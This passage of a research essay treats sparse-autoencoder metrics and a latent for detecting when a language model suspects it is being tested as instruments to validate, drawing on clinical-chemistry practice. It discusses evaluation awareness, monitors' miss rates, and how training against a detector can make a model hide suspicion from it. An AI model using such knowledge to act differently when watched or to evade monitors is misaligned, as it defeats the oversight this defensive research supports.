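With 10 latents deleted, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP varied by 39% of its mean, partly because the mean is close to zero. RAVEL is also less stable than it looks. Its score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. Each of these rates varied by nearly 0.02 between runs, but apparently in opposite directions, so the average hardly changed.

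The last column shows how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be, if a researcher scores each once, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If one score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two has variance $2\sigma^2$. Five runs give only an estimate $s$ of the standard deviation, so Chanin uses the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its 95% cutoff is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a known standard deviation:

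$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with 500 latents deleted, this is $3.93 \times 0.022 \approx 0.086$. A researcher who scored two SAEs once each and got 0.35 and 0.42 would have no good evidence that the second was better.

Averaging $S$ runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to $t \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. That is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five, or 0.050 and 0.032 for this score. Chanin gives lower multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, but they do not follow from the formula. The thresholds are only rough guides for other SAEs, because the standard deviation differed by up to a factor of about two among the four that Chanin tested.

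### Changes during training and between similar designs

A useful score should generally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents deleted fell for all four SAEs. With 10 latents deleted, SCR still fell for two of them. The faster of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, about twice the minimum reliable difference.

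One possible defence is that longer training splits concepts across more latents, so deleting a fixed number removes less of each concept. Karvonen and colleagues suggest splitting as one reason SCR gets worse in larger dictionaries. But splitting should lower the score most when few latents are deleted, whereas TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 latents deleted and fell for all four with 50 or more deleted.

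Researchers often need to compare designs that differ much less than these. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each, scored them at nine points in training, and split the variation in each score into differences between variants, between seeds, and between points in training. In simulations of pure noise, differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

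Only 7 of 34 scores passed that mark. They were three closely related measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that ever activate, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one and with five latents. For SCR with 10 latents deleted, the variant explained 9% of the variation and the training seed explained 45%, and a different variant scored best with each seed.

The other 27 scores may not all be faulty, because nobody knows how much the four variants differ in real quality, and there may be no difference for a score to detect. But for many of these scores, a researcher who trains each variant once and picks the one with the best score is mostly choosing based on chance effects of the random seed.

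### Comparison with known features

A score could be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked three of the scores on artificial activations with known features, using 35 SAEs of five designs. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their true quality. MCC measures whether the latents have the right directions, and F1 measures whether they are active at the right times.

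| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

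Sparse probing did best, though Chanin's standard is lenient because it accepts a score that tracks either measure of quality. The evidence is weaker on when a latent is active, which matters to someone who uses it as a monitor. The single-feature test also becomes too easy with 16 latents, where almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation with quality changed sign as the number of deleted latents grew. TPP tracked MCC better on rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn than on features they should have learned. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP. The label score and RAVEL have not been tested this way, because the test uses artificial activations, which have no text to label and no language model to edit.

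The case for Matryoshka SAEs rested partly on SCR and TPP, but it still holds without them. The design also led on sparse probing and RAVEL, and it recovered known features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests.

### Which scores bear on which use

The arrhythmia drugs improved a marker that was not on the causal path to survival. Whether a better score makes a dictionary more useful depends on the use. Reconstruction matters because information that an SAE discards cannot be recovered from its latents. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that their harmful-intent probe performed worse on reconstructed activations. But an SAE can preserve information without dividing it usefully among its latents.

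Chanin tested the other scores by shuffling the directions in a good SAE, so that every latent was still active on the same text but was paired with the wrong direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and the label score did not change beyond their normal noise, but RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

The shuffling is harmless for a monitor that only reads activations, so sparse probing and the label score could still be relevant there. Steering or editing a model depends on the directions, and a good label score is no evidence that they are right. RAVEL is much closer to that use because it involves editing and checking the results. But it covers only facts about cities and Nobel laureates, so it may not predict how well someone could suppress a model's representation of being tested.

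### Raising a score without improving the dictionary

When researchers keep whichever design scores highest, they favour anything that raises the score, even if it does not improve the dictionary. Reconstruction is especially vulnerable to this because training optimises it directly and researchers then use it to compare the resulting dictionaries. For example, Matching Pursuit SAEs can reconstruct better by using latents for features that are absent.

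In the artificial test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, several SAE designs reconstructed well but missed most true features. When the features ranged from common to very rare, even the best design recovered only 43% of them, and nearly all of those were among the most common. A rare feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can score well without it.

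The same paper restricted SAEs for real language models by keeping some of their parts random, or close to random. These scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs:

| Score | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs still learned a good deal, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against the scores. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, that leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6, and the encoder trained freely. Chanin also tested an SAE with fully random weights, and it did clearly worse on all six scores. Sparse probing, for example, fell from 0.86 to 0.74. The scores can therefore detect an SAE that has learned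 nothing, but severely limiting what an SAE can learn may lower them by only a few hundredths.

Heap and colleagues got similar label scores from trained networks and networks with random weights, so selecting for good labels could favour latents that follow regularities in the text over latents that reflect what the model learned. In vision models, Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE beat the trained ones on a measure that compares which images are close neighbours before and after encoding.

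These studies show that a score can rise without quality improving. None of them selected designs by one score over many rounds, so they don't show how quickly a field competing on that score would be misled.

### Evidence across many dictionaries

Prentice required a surrogate to do more than correlate with the outcome, and the most convincing medical evidence for a surrogate comes from many trials. For dictionaries, each change to the training recipe could count as a trial. Researchers would measure how much each change affected the quality score and success on a real task, then check whether the effect on the score predicts the effect on task success across many changes.

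In the closest existing study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's label score with how well its latents could steer the model towards a chosen concept. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so choosing the SAE with the better label score from a pair would pick the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

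If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a $\tau$ of 0.30 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \times 0.30\right) \approx 0.45,$$

with an interval from about 0.25 to 0.61. The whole interval is below 0.70, so by the German health institute's rule the label score would be invalid as a surrogate for steering. Noise in either score lowers the correlation, though, and the true link could be stronger.

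The link also varied with sparsity. It was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents, with no clear link among those with 520 or more. A laboratory therefore could not assume that evidence from one range of designs applies to another.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that changed the model's predictions most, which at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. The percentage gain was unrelated to the label score ($\tau = -0.07$). They conclude that interpretability may not matter for the most effective latents. That goes too far, because an SAE that steered badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain. The relevant comparison is between the label score and the final steering score. Steering success is itself rated by a language model, so it is an intermediate measure rather than a real outcome.

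The study by Klotz and colleagues is another partial example. Among their SAEs for bird images, those that better matched people's annotations also responded more reliably to controlled edits. For everyday scenes, the relationship was close to zero or negative, depending on how the researchers matched latents to concepts.

A laboratory that wants a latent for selecting transcripts could run a more relevant study by training, for example, 30 pairs of dictionaries, with one design choice differing within each pair. For each pair, it would compare the change in sae-probes score with the change in the share of known suspicious transcripts that the latent catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The laboratory should also retrain each dictionary, because a design could raise both numbers while making the latent harder to find again.

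### Where the scores are useful

The improvement from sparse probing to sae-probes shows that researchers can make a noisy proxy less noisy. The older version uses five datasets, while the newer one uses 113 and sets the classifier's sparsity penalty by cross-validation, trying several strengths and keeping the one that works best on held-out examples. With one latent, the standard deviation fell from 0.009 to 0.001 and the minimum reliable difference from 0.035 to 0.004. Both changes were introduced together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, so more data might make their scores less noisy too, but that alone would not explain why the scores fall during training.

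Researchers can also bring a proxy closer to what it stands for. EleutherAI replaced the label score with a test in which a judge sees five passages and must find the one that does not activate the latent. People chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across 105 latents, a language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83. The human judges were the paper's authors, and the test still measures only whether people can see a pattern. But it removes the errors that come from writing and scoring a label.

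Proxies are also more trustworthy for large differences than for small ones. When Chanin compared the four very different SAEs, the scores' rankings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44. For the four similar variants, the average was 0.08. A laboratory could therefore use sae-probes to discard poor designs with little effort. If two remaining dictionaries scored 0.763 and 0.770 with one latent, the gap would exceed the noise, but it would be a difference in average score over 113 concepts that people can label in text. A laboratory choosing between them as monitors for unspoken suspicion would learn more by counting how many known cases each one misses.

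## Setting acceptance limits and deciding on a tool

A laboratory can use a count of missed cases to choose a tool only if it has decided how many misses it can accept. Laboratories that measure drugs in blood usually take such limits from a fixed rule, while clinical chemists try to base them on how an error would affect patients.

### Fixed limits for drug assays

Under the drug industry's rules, as Cummings and colleagues describe them, repeated readings of a prepared sample should vary by less than 15%, or 20% at the lowest concentration the assay can quantify. In routine use, technicians follow the 4:6:15 rule, adding six control samples to each run and accepting the run if at least four read within 15% of their known values. For biomarkers, the default limit is 25%, or 30% at the lowest concentration, and a laboratory can argue for a different figure.

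Cummings and colleagues advise against the rule because a run can pass with a third of its controls outside the limit, and a third of the patients' results may then be outside it too. For example, an unbiased assay with a standard deviation of 15% would pass about 71% of its runs, even though about 32% of its readings are wrong by more than 15%.

A fixed limit can also reject a usable assay. In *Issues on fit-for-purpose validation of a panel of ELISAs*, Brookes, Cummings and colleagues (2010) therefore measured the error of 17 antibody-based assays before setting any limit. The 16 readings they took at each of three concentrations always varied by less than 20%, so they set the limit at 20% around each assay's average. In the next two or three runs, 15 of the 17 assays stayed within it.

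This procedure shows that an assay is consistent, but not that it is accurate enough for a particular decision. The manufacturer had not stated exact concentrations for the controls, so the researchers could not measure bias. The limit also came from the assays' own performance, so a noisier set of assays would have produced a looser limit.

### Total error and the accuracy profile

An assay can meet separate limits on bias and precision and still give many bad results. If its readings are 10% too high on average and have a standard deviation of 10%, it meets a 15% limit on each, but only about 69% of its readings will be within 15% of the true value. Cummings and colleagues prefer to set limits on total error, which combines bias and imprecision.

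Their recommended tool is the accuracy profile, a graph that shows, at each concentration, the range in which a future reading will probably fall. The assay passes where the whole range lies inside the acceptance limit. In a simplified form, the range is

$$\text{bias} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $n$ readings and $t$ allows for having estimated it from so few. The full method also separates variation within a day from variation between days.

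A French pharmaceutical society recommends measuring three concentrations three times a day for three days, which gives nine readings of each. With a bias of 4% and a standard deviation of 5%, the 95% range from nine readings runs from about −8% to +16%, so the assay fails a 15% limit. If 30 readings gave the same bias and standard deviation, the range would end at about +14% and the assay would pass. A laboratory that takes fewer readings therefore needs a smaller bias or standard deviation to pass.

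A latent's activation has no true value to compare it with, but a laboratory can calculate the error in a result based on the latent, such as the share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test. If the true share is $p$, the latent misses a fraction $m$ of real cases, and it flags a fraction $f$ of the others, then on average

$$\text{reported share} - \text{true share} = (1-p)f - pm.$$

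With a true share of 2%, a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the two errors almost cancel, so the reported share is nearly exact. If the true share rose to 10% in the next model version, the reported share would be about 8.4% with the same error rates. The laboratory therefore needs separate limits on misses and false alarms as well as on bias.

### Where a limit should come from

Clinical chemists recognise the three sources for a limit that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine set out at a conference in Milan in 2014. The most direct is the effect of measurement error on patients' outcomes. Another is biological variation (how much the substance varies within one person and between people). If neither is available, chemists use the state of the art, the best performance current methods achieve.

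A common rule based on biological variation limits bias to

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{CV_I^2 + CV_G^2},$$

where $CV_I$ is the percentage variation within a person and $CV_G$ the variation between people. For the liver enzyme GGT, these are roughly 13% and 42%, which gives a limit of about 11%. If readings are normally distributed, a bias of that size raises the share of healthy people outside the normal range from 5% to about 5.7%.

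For a latent, the nearest equivalent to biological variation is how much its reading changes when someone rewords a transcript without changing its meaning. Errors much smaller than that change would rarely matter. The state of the art is a poor basis for acceptance limits in interpretability. If the best dictionaries shared only 40% of their latents between training runs, a limit set this way would accept 40% for every use. Outcomes are the best basis when a laboratory knows what it will do with a reading and the consequences of each mistake.

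### The dispute over the FDA's guidance

The FDA's *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers*, issued in January 2025 and reissued in April 2026, calls for a fit-for-purpose approach. If a company will use the data to support a regulatory decision, such as a drug's approval, the agency recommends full validation under ICH M10, an international guideline for drug assays. For internal decisions, such as which drug candidate to develop, the company can decide how much validation to do.

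The European Bioanalysis Forum, an industry group, quickly objected. IQVIA's *FDA Guidance for Industry on Bioanalytical Method Validation (BMV) for Biomarkers* reports two main complaints from the group, that the guidance never mentions context of use and that M10 explicitly excludes biomarkers. Stephen Lowes, who wrote the IQVIA article, calls fixed criteria flawed for biomarkers because the accuracy required depends on how large a change matters for the decision. He adds that this does not always justify looser limits. For example, if a doctor must act on a 10% fall in a marker, even a 15% limit is too loose.

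The complaint about context of use is partly about wording, since the FDA does tie the amount of validation to how the company will use the data. The agency also calls M10 a starting point and accepts justified departures from it. But it divides uses into only two broad groups and doesn't explain how to derive a limit from a purpose. A cautious company therefore has a reason to adopt M10's limits whether or not they suit its marker.

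The FDA's division would also work badly for AI, because a laboratory's decision to release a model is internal in the FDA's sense but may harm people outside the laboratory if it is wrong. The possible harm is a better guide to how much validation is needed. *A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use statement* (Cowan, Kunz and Blattmann, 2024) makes whoever requests the data responsible for stating its use. In an AI laboratory, that would be the people who decide on the release. They should also set the acceptance limits, because the researchers who built the dictionary have an interest in seeing it pass.

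### Standards proposed for interpretability

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They match each requirement to a purpose. Developers need falsifiable claims to fix a known fault, reproducible ones to detect bad reasoning behind a good answer, and predictive ones to anticipate failures nobody has seen. They then rate four families of methods:

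| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from concepts that experts choose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three requirements, and the ratings do not cover circuit tracing. A single "no" for SAE reproducibility is too coarse for choosing a tool, because in one study the share of stable latents ranged from 3% to 64% depending on how many latents were active at once.

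Lan and colleagues offer checklists of common mistakes and ways to test for them. An auditor examining a latent that supposedly represents a concept should check how many real instances of the concept activate it and whether it reappears in other training runs. They also describe a hypothetical audit of a claim to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's main results but reject the claim because the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

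Measuring an intervention's effect only by the probability of "urgent" is a mistake. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 10%, "non-urgent" 20% and other words 70%, and an intervention changes these to 20%, 40% and 40%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely. When the auditors compare the scores of the two answers directly, several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect.

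In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues propose judging methods on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. They give formulas for each. For example, sensitivity to training settings is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the average result.

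They say a strong method should do well on all five, but some uses require less. A latent that helps choose transcripts for review must reliably accompany suspicion, but it does not have to cause the model's behaviour. However, their protocol begins with the user defining success criteria, and a laboratory could set its acceptance limits at that step.

| Proposal | Numerical limits | Connection to a use |
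|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | None | Match each requirement to a broad purpose |
| Lan and colleagues | Only sample grades for whether a circuit has unnecessary parts | Leave the tolerance to be set in advance for each case |
| Barez and colleagues | None | Ask users for success criteria, but set priorities by type of method |
| Méloux and colleagues | Mean circuit overlap above 0.8 | None |

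Lan and colleagues oppose universal thresholds because the right value often depends on the case, and Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. Both points are good reasons to avoid one number for the whole field, but a laboratory can still set a number for a single decision whose consequences it knows.

### Limits for the suspicion latent

The laboratory with the latent labelled "the model suspects a test" could set its limits as follows. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

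The researcher has time for 20 experiments to test hypotheses the latent suggests. She considers the latent worth using for this purpose if at least four of its suggestions turn out to affect the model's behaviour, so she can accept up to four false leads in every five.

To choose transcripts for review, the laboratory has to screen 20,000, of which reviewers can read 600. A false alarm rate of 2% would take up about 400 of those 600 places. The laboratory can accept many misses, because a flawed scenario usually appears in several transcripts. If the model suspects a test in five of them and the latent misses 40% of cases independently, it will miss all five about 1% of the time. Misses are unlikely to be independent when the transcripts share a cue, so the limit on misses has to apply to each kind of cue separately.

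For the release decision, the laboratory will trust its alignment tests if the model suspects a test in less than 2% of transcripts. It can tolerate a reported share that is 0.1 percentage points too low. False alarms can offset misses in the reported share, so the laboratory leaves them out of this calculation and sets the highest acceptable miss rate at $0.1/2 = 5\%$. It also limits false alarms to 0.5%, so that a model that never suspects a test will usually pass.

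| | Suggesting hypotheses | Choosing transcripts | Supporting a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the reported share | No limit | No limit, since nobody reports a share | At most 0.1 points too low at a true share of 2% |
| Stability across reruns | No limit | No limit while the dictionary stays the same | At least 80% of retrained dictionaries lead to the same conclusion |
| Missed cases | No limit | 40% for each kind of cue | 5% for each kind of cue |
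| False alarms | 80% of suggestions | 2% of transcripts without suspicion | 0.5% of transcripts without suspicion |

The 5% limit also determines how the laboratory should interpret the final test results. If the true share were 2%, the latent would flag at least 95 of 5,000 transcripts on average. The laboratory could set a maximum of 75 flags, which leaves some margin for chance. A model that never suspected a test would produce about 25 flags.

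### Tests and pass marks

The laboratory writes down its tests before collecting the data and chooses the latent's cutoff using separate transcripts. For the two more demanding uses, it sorts known cases by five kinds of cue. The known cases must include some where the model does not mention its suspicion. The laboratory can look for these by removing the cues and checking whether the behaviour changes.

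| Use | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | 20 suggestions, each followed by an experiment | At least 4 affect behaviour |
| Choosing transcripts | 60 known cases of each kind, 1,000 blanks | At most 17 misses of each kind and 12 false alarms |
| Supporting a release decision | 200 known cases of each kind, 2,000 blanks, 14 retrained dictionaries | At most 4 misses of each kind and 4 false alarms, with all 14 dictionaries in agreement |

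The researcher just counts successes, because a mistake would do her little harm. The other pass marks are stricter than the limits. If the transcripts are independent, a latent exactly at one of the limits would pass the corresponding test less than 5% of the time. If only 80% of retrained dictionaries led to the same conclusion, the chance of all 14 agreeing would be $0.8^{14}$, or about 4%. The laboratory should compare the dictionaries on a set with enough known cases to exceed the pass mark for flags, because on a set with few cases, a dictionary with no suspicion latent would also report few flags and appear to agree.

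The release test needs large samples so that a good latent has a fair chance of passing. The laboratory could also show a miss rate below 5% with 60 cases of each kind and no misses allowed. But a latent that misses 1% of cases would then fail for at least one of the five kinds about 95% of the time. With 200 cases of each kind and up to four misses allowed per kind, it would pass for all five about 77% of the time.

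### Three decisions

Suppose that six of the 20 suggestions affect the model's behaviour. The laboratory accepts the latent as a tool for suggesting hypotheses. It could still compare this result with suggestions from a language model that reads the same transcripts, since using the language model might be cheaper.

In the test for choosing transcripts, the latent flags 9 of the 1,000 blanks. It misses 6, 9, 11 and 14 of the 60 cases for four kinds of cue, but 41 of the 60 with staged company emails. The overall miss rate is 27%, which would have looked acceptable if the laboratory had set a limit only on that rate. Instead, the laboratory accepts the latent only for the other four kinds and sends reviewers a random sample of the transcripts with company emails. At the observed false alarm rate, the 20,000 transcripts would produce only about 180 false alarms, so the reviewers have time for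 the sample.

The laboratory decides not to use the latent for the release decision. The latent's activation is exactly zero on 38 of the 41 missed emails, so no cutoff could bring the miss rate for that kind of cue below 63%. The laboratory therefore doesn't need to collect the larger sample or retrain the dictionary 14 times.

Any replacement, such as a linear probe, has to meet the same limits. If the laboratory adds a more specific latent for staged emails, it has to test the pair on new cases, because it will have chosen the second latent to fit the old ones. If every available tool fails, the laboratory should not relax the limits. It could instead base the release decision on whether removing test cues changes the model's behaviour, which requires no internal reading.

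### When to test again

Each acceptance covers one model version, dictionary, cutoff and kind of text. If any of these changes, the laboratory must decide how much of the validation to repeat. Drug makers face a similar decision when a manufacturing process changes. The FDA's 2015 guidance on testing medicines, which *FDA Guidance on analytical procedures and methods validation published* summarises, encourages them to base that decision on risk.

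A small check can sometimes replace the full test. When Brookes and colleagues received a new batch of assay kits, they measured each of three controls eight times and accepted the batch if the average had moved by less than 25%. A laboratory that retrains its dictionary on the same model could find the matching latent and run it on a saved set of known cases and blanks. If the results changed much, it would repeat the full test.

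A new model version requires more work. A control sample contains the same protein whichever kit a technician uses, but a transcript is a known case because of how a particular model responded to it. The new version may not suspect a test where the old one did, or may respond to cues that the old one ignored. The laboratory therefore has to find new cases as well as check the latent.

New kinds of text can also invalidate an earlier result. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat data to find a latent for refusing requests, but the latent did not carry over to web text.

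Saved controls can miss a change if they differ too much from real samples. Brookes and colleagues found that purified proteins stayed stable for three months at −80°C, but in frozen plasma from five cancer patients, readings for one of the proteins they studied rose by 26–62% over the same period. An AI laboratory could reduce this risk by regularly adding recent transcripts to its controls, including some the latent did not flag.

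## Where the comparison with clinical chemistry breaks down

The procedure for accepting or rejecting the suspicion latent comes from laboratories that measure molecules, and a latent differs from a molecule in ways that could undermine the comparison. Medicine has faced versions of most of these problems, but its solutions do not always work for latents.

### Whether the target exists without the instrument

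A blood test measures sodium that was already there, but a latent exists only because someone trained a dictionary. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of a 2026 framework for judging claims about how neural networks work, describes the problem this way: "The instrument creates the object".

Laboratories accept some assays that have no calibration standard, but this only partly answers the objection, because an assay can lack a calibrated scale and still detect something that exists independently of it. The cell-death test that Cummings and colleagues describe gives its results only as absorbed light, but it proved useful in trials both for showing that a drug had acted and for predicting which patients would respond to chemotherapy. It detects packets of DNA that dying cells release, which are in the blood whether or not anyone runs the test.

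Agreement between different instruments would be a better answer. Žliobaitė notes that thermometers based on expansion, electrical resistance and infrared radiation count as measuring one quantity because they agree once calibrated. Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist across dictionary sizes, and they use an analogy to explain why separate dictionaries might converge. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could save effort by coining one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so they might as well start with separate words for "tree" and "pavement".

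*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared SAEs with independent component analysis (ICA), a much older method. ICA has no sparsity penalty and looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far from a bell curve as possible. For each ICA direction in three language models, Liu and Han found the most similar direction in a public SAE. In a random sample from each model, the median best match had a cosine similarity of about 0.43. Random directions would give 0.15 or less, so the two methods find some of the same structure. But researchers usually require 0.7 to count latents from two training runs as the same, and the worst-matched ICA directions had no real counterpart.

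It is therefore reasonable to think that some latents reflect units that exist in the model regardless of the method used to find them, but not to assume this of any particular latent. This hardly matters when the laboratory uses a latent to choose transcripts, because it measures the latent's errors directly. If the laboratory uses the latent to make a claim about what the model suspects, it should at least check that a different method picks out the same transcripts.

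### Thousands of readings at once

A sodium test returns one number, while a large dictionary can return 131,072, one for each latent. If a researcher tested every latent for a link with suspicion at a 5% significance threshold, about 6,550 would pass even if none were linked.

Geneticists and protein chemists have the same problem when they measure thousands of genes or proteins in one sample. Cummings and colleagues say these technologies often yield only candidates, which a more robust, conventional method must then verify. The researcher could likewise use one set of transcripts to pick 20 latents and a fresh set to test them. With only 20 tests, she can accept results that chance would produce at most 0.25% of the time and keep the risk of any false positive to about 5%.

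The second test should also be of a different kind, because screening scores can be poor guides to what a latent does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected latents by a regression coefficient and then steered the model with them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined latents whose directions closely matched those of the features they were supposed to represent. Of these latents, 9% in a well-trained SAE and 77% in a degraded one never activated when the feature was present.

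Confirming candidate latents one by one can still miss effects that depend on several of them together. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact. Suppressing all three left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre grammatical but without their content, with placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

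### Labels that somebody had to write

Those 131,072 readings come from a real dictionary. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the online catalogue Neuronpedia has automatic labels for 129,642 of the dictionary's latents. Interpreting each latent requires guessing what it represents, whereas a chemist measuring sodium already knows what sodium is.

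The labels given to latents are guesses, and they can be too narrow or wrong. Liu and Han checked a Gemma latent that Neuronpedia labelled as positive affirmations and encouragement. It read 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 when they changed the woman to a man, and about 41 for a man who loves cars and football. All three sentences are equally positive, so the latent seems to have more to do with gender than with positivity.

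A label can also correctly describe when a latent is active but not what steering with it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with a latent labelled as the model's disclaimer that it is an AI. Without steering, the disclaimer appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. When they steered strongly towards the latent, the disclaimer disappeared. At half that strength, the model sounded like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A planned search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no other coherent switch of this kind. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already losing coherence at the strengths that changed its style.

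Medicine also relies on human judgement. A pathologist's grade for the staining of a tissue sample is an opinion, which laboratories validate with positive and negative controls. Researchers can validate a latent's label in the same way, provided the controls are new. Mechanistic Validity argues that the usual evidence is circular, because the passages that activate a latent most strongly are used first to suggest the label and then to prove it. Near misses make better controls, which for the suspicion latent would include short stories about exams and messages from users who openly ask for help writing a test.

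### Models that change

Every new model is a new material, so the laboratory has to find new known cases for it. Researchers are trying to reduce this work by fitting one dictionary to several models. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained a dictionary on four language models and then attached other models without changing the latents or their descriptions. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates each model's activations into a common space before applying the dictionary. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same, even when one was OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

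A shared latent still needs checking in each model, because the translation is part of the instrument and may lose or distort something. The testing procedure may carry over best. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which latents would steer a model cleanly, using statistics available before any steering. The approach beat simple baselines in all four models, but the most informative statistic differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how closely neighbouring latents crowded a latent's direction, and in Gemma it was the length of the latent's encoder vector. Clinical chemists similarly apply one validation protocol to blood and urine without expecting the same results.

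Training creates a harder problem. Blood does not adapt to the test, but a developer could penalise a model whenever the suspicion latent is active. The model might then stop suspecting tests, or it might represent the suspicion in a way the latent no longer detects. Either change would lower the reading. A developer can also cause this problem unintentionally by training 20 versions and releasing the one with the fewest alarms, which favours versions in which the latent detects suspicion poorly. Even without such pressure, training history can affect a tool's performance, as Szablewski and colleagues found with planted quirks.

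Some medical targets also change. A virus can mutate until a genetic test no longer detects it, so laboratories test for several parts of its genome. An AI developer has an advantage because it controls training and can keep a detector out of it. It would also have to reserve at least one check, such as removing test cues and observing the model's behaviour, that it never uses to decide which version of the model to keep. Once a detector has influenced training, its earlier validation no longer applies.

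### Reference laboratories and regulators

A hospital laboratory can rely on outside organizations to vouch for its work. Reference laboratories assign trusted values to materials, proficiency schemes send identical samples to many laboratories and compare their results, and regulators decide which tests may guide treatment.

National metrology institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards, have begun to work on AI. The British institute, NPL, sets out its plans in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which also names counterparts in Germany, France, South Korea and the United States. NPL wants to supply benchmark datasets, methods for stating the uncertainty of an AI system's outputs, and testing services. Its projects include AI that reads mammograms, monitors heart rhythms or classifies pollen. Ordinary metrology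 suits these tasks because experts can usually establish the right answer without the AI, unlike when the question is whether a model has a suspicion it doesn't express.

NPL expects to leave ongoing certification and governance to regulators and specialised organisations. It also concedes that metrologists' thoroughness makes it hard to keep up with AI, and that metrology institutes have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies.

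AI security institutes are closer to the subject. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defines how well an explanation fits a model. Ayonrinde works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Such a definition could become part of a standard, but it does not provide a way to compare one laboratory's readings with another's.

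A proficiency scheme for interpretability would be feasible. An institute could first determine in which of 1,000 transcripts the test cues change a model's behaviour, then give several teams the same model and transcripts. Each team would estimate the share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test. The spread of estimates would show how much the result depends on who does the measuring. For the most capable models, developers would have to give the teams access to the internals.

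### Construct validity, the rival from psychology

Psychologists have long measured things like anxiety, for which there is no sample containing a known amount. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging such tests by construct validity, meaning how well the results fit a network of predictions about the thing being measured. If the latent measures suspicion, its reading should fall when someone removes the test cues, stay low on stories about exams, and rise as a scenario becomes less believable.

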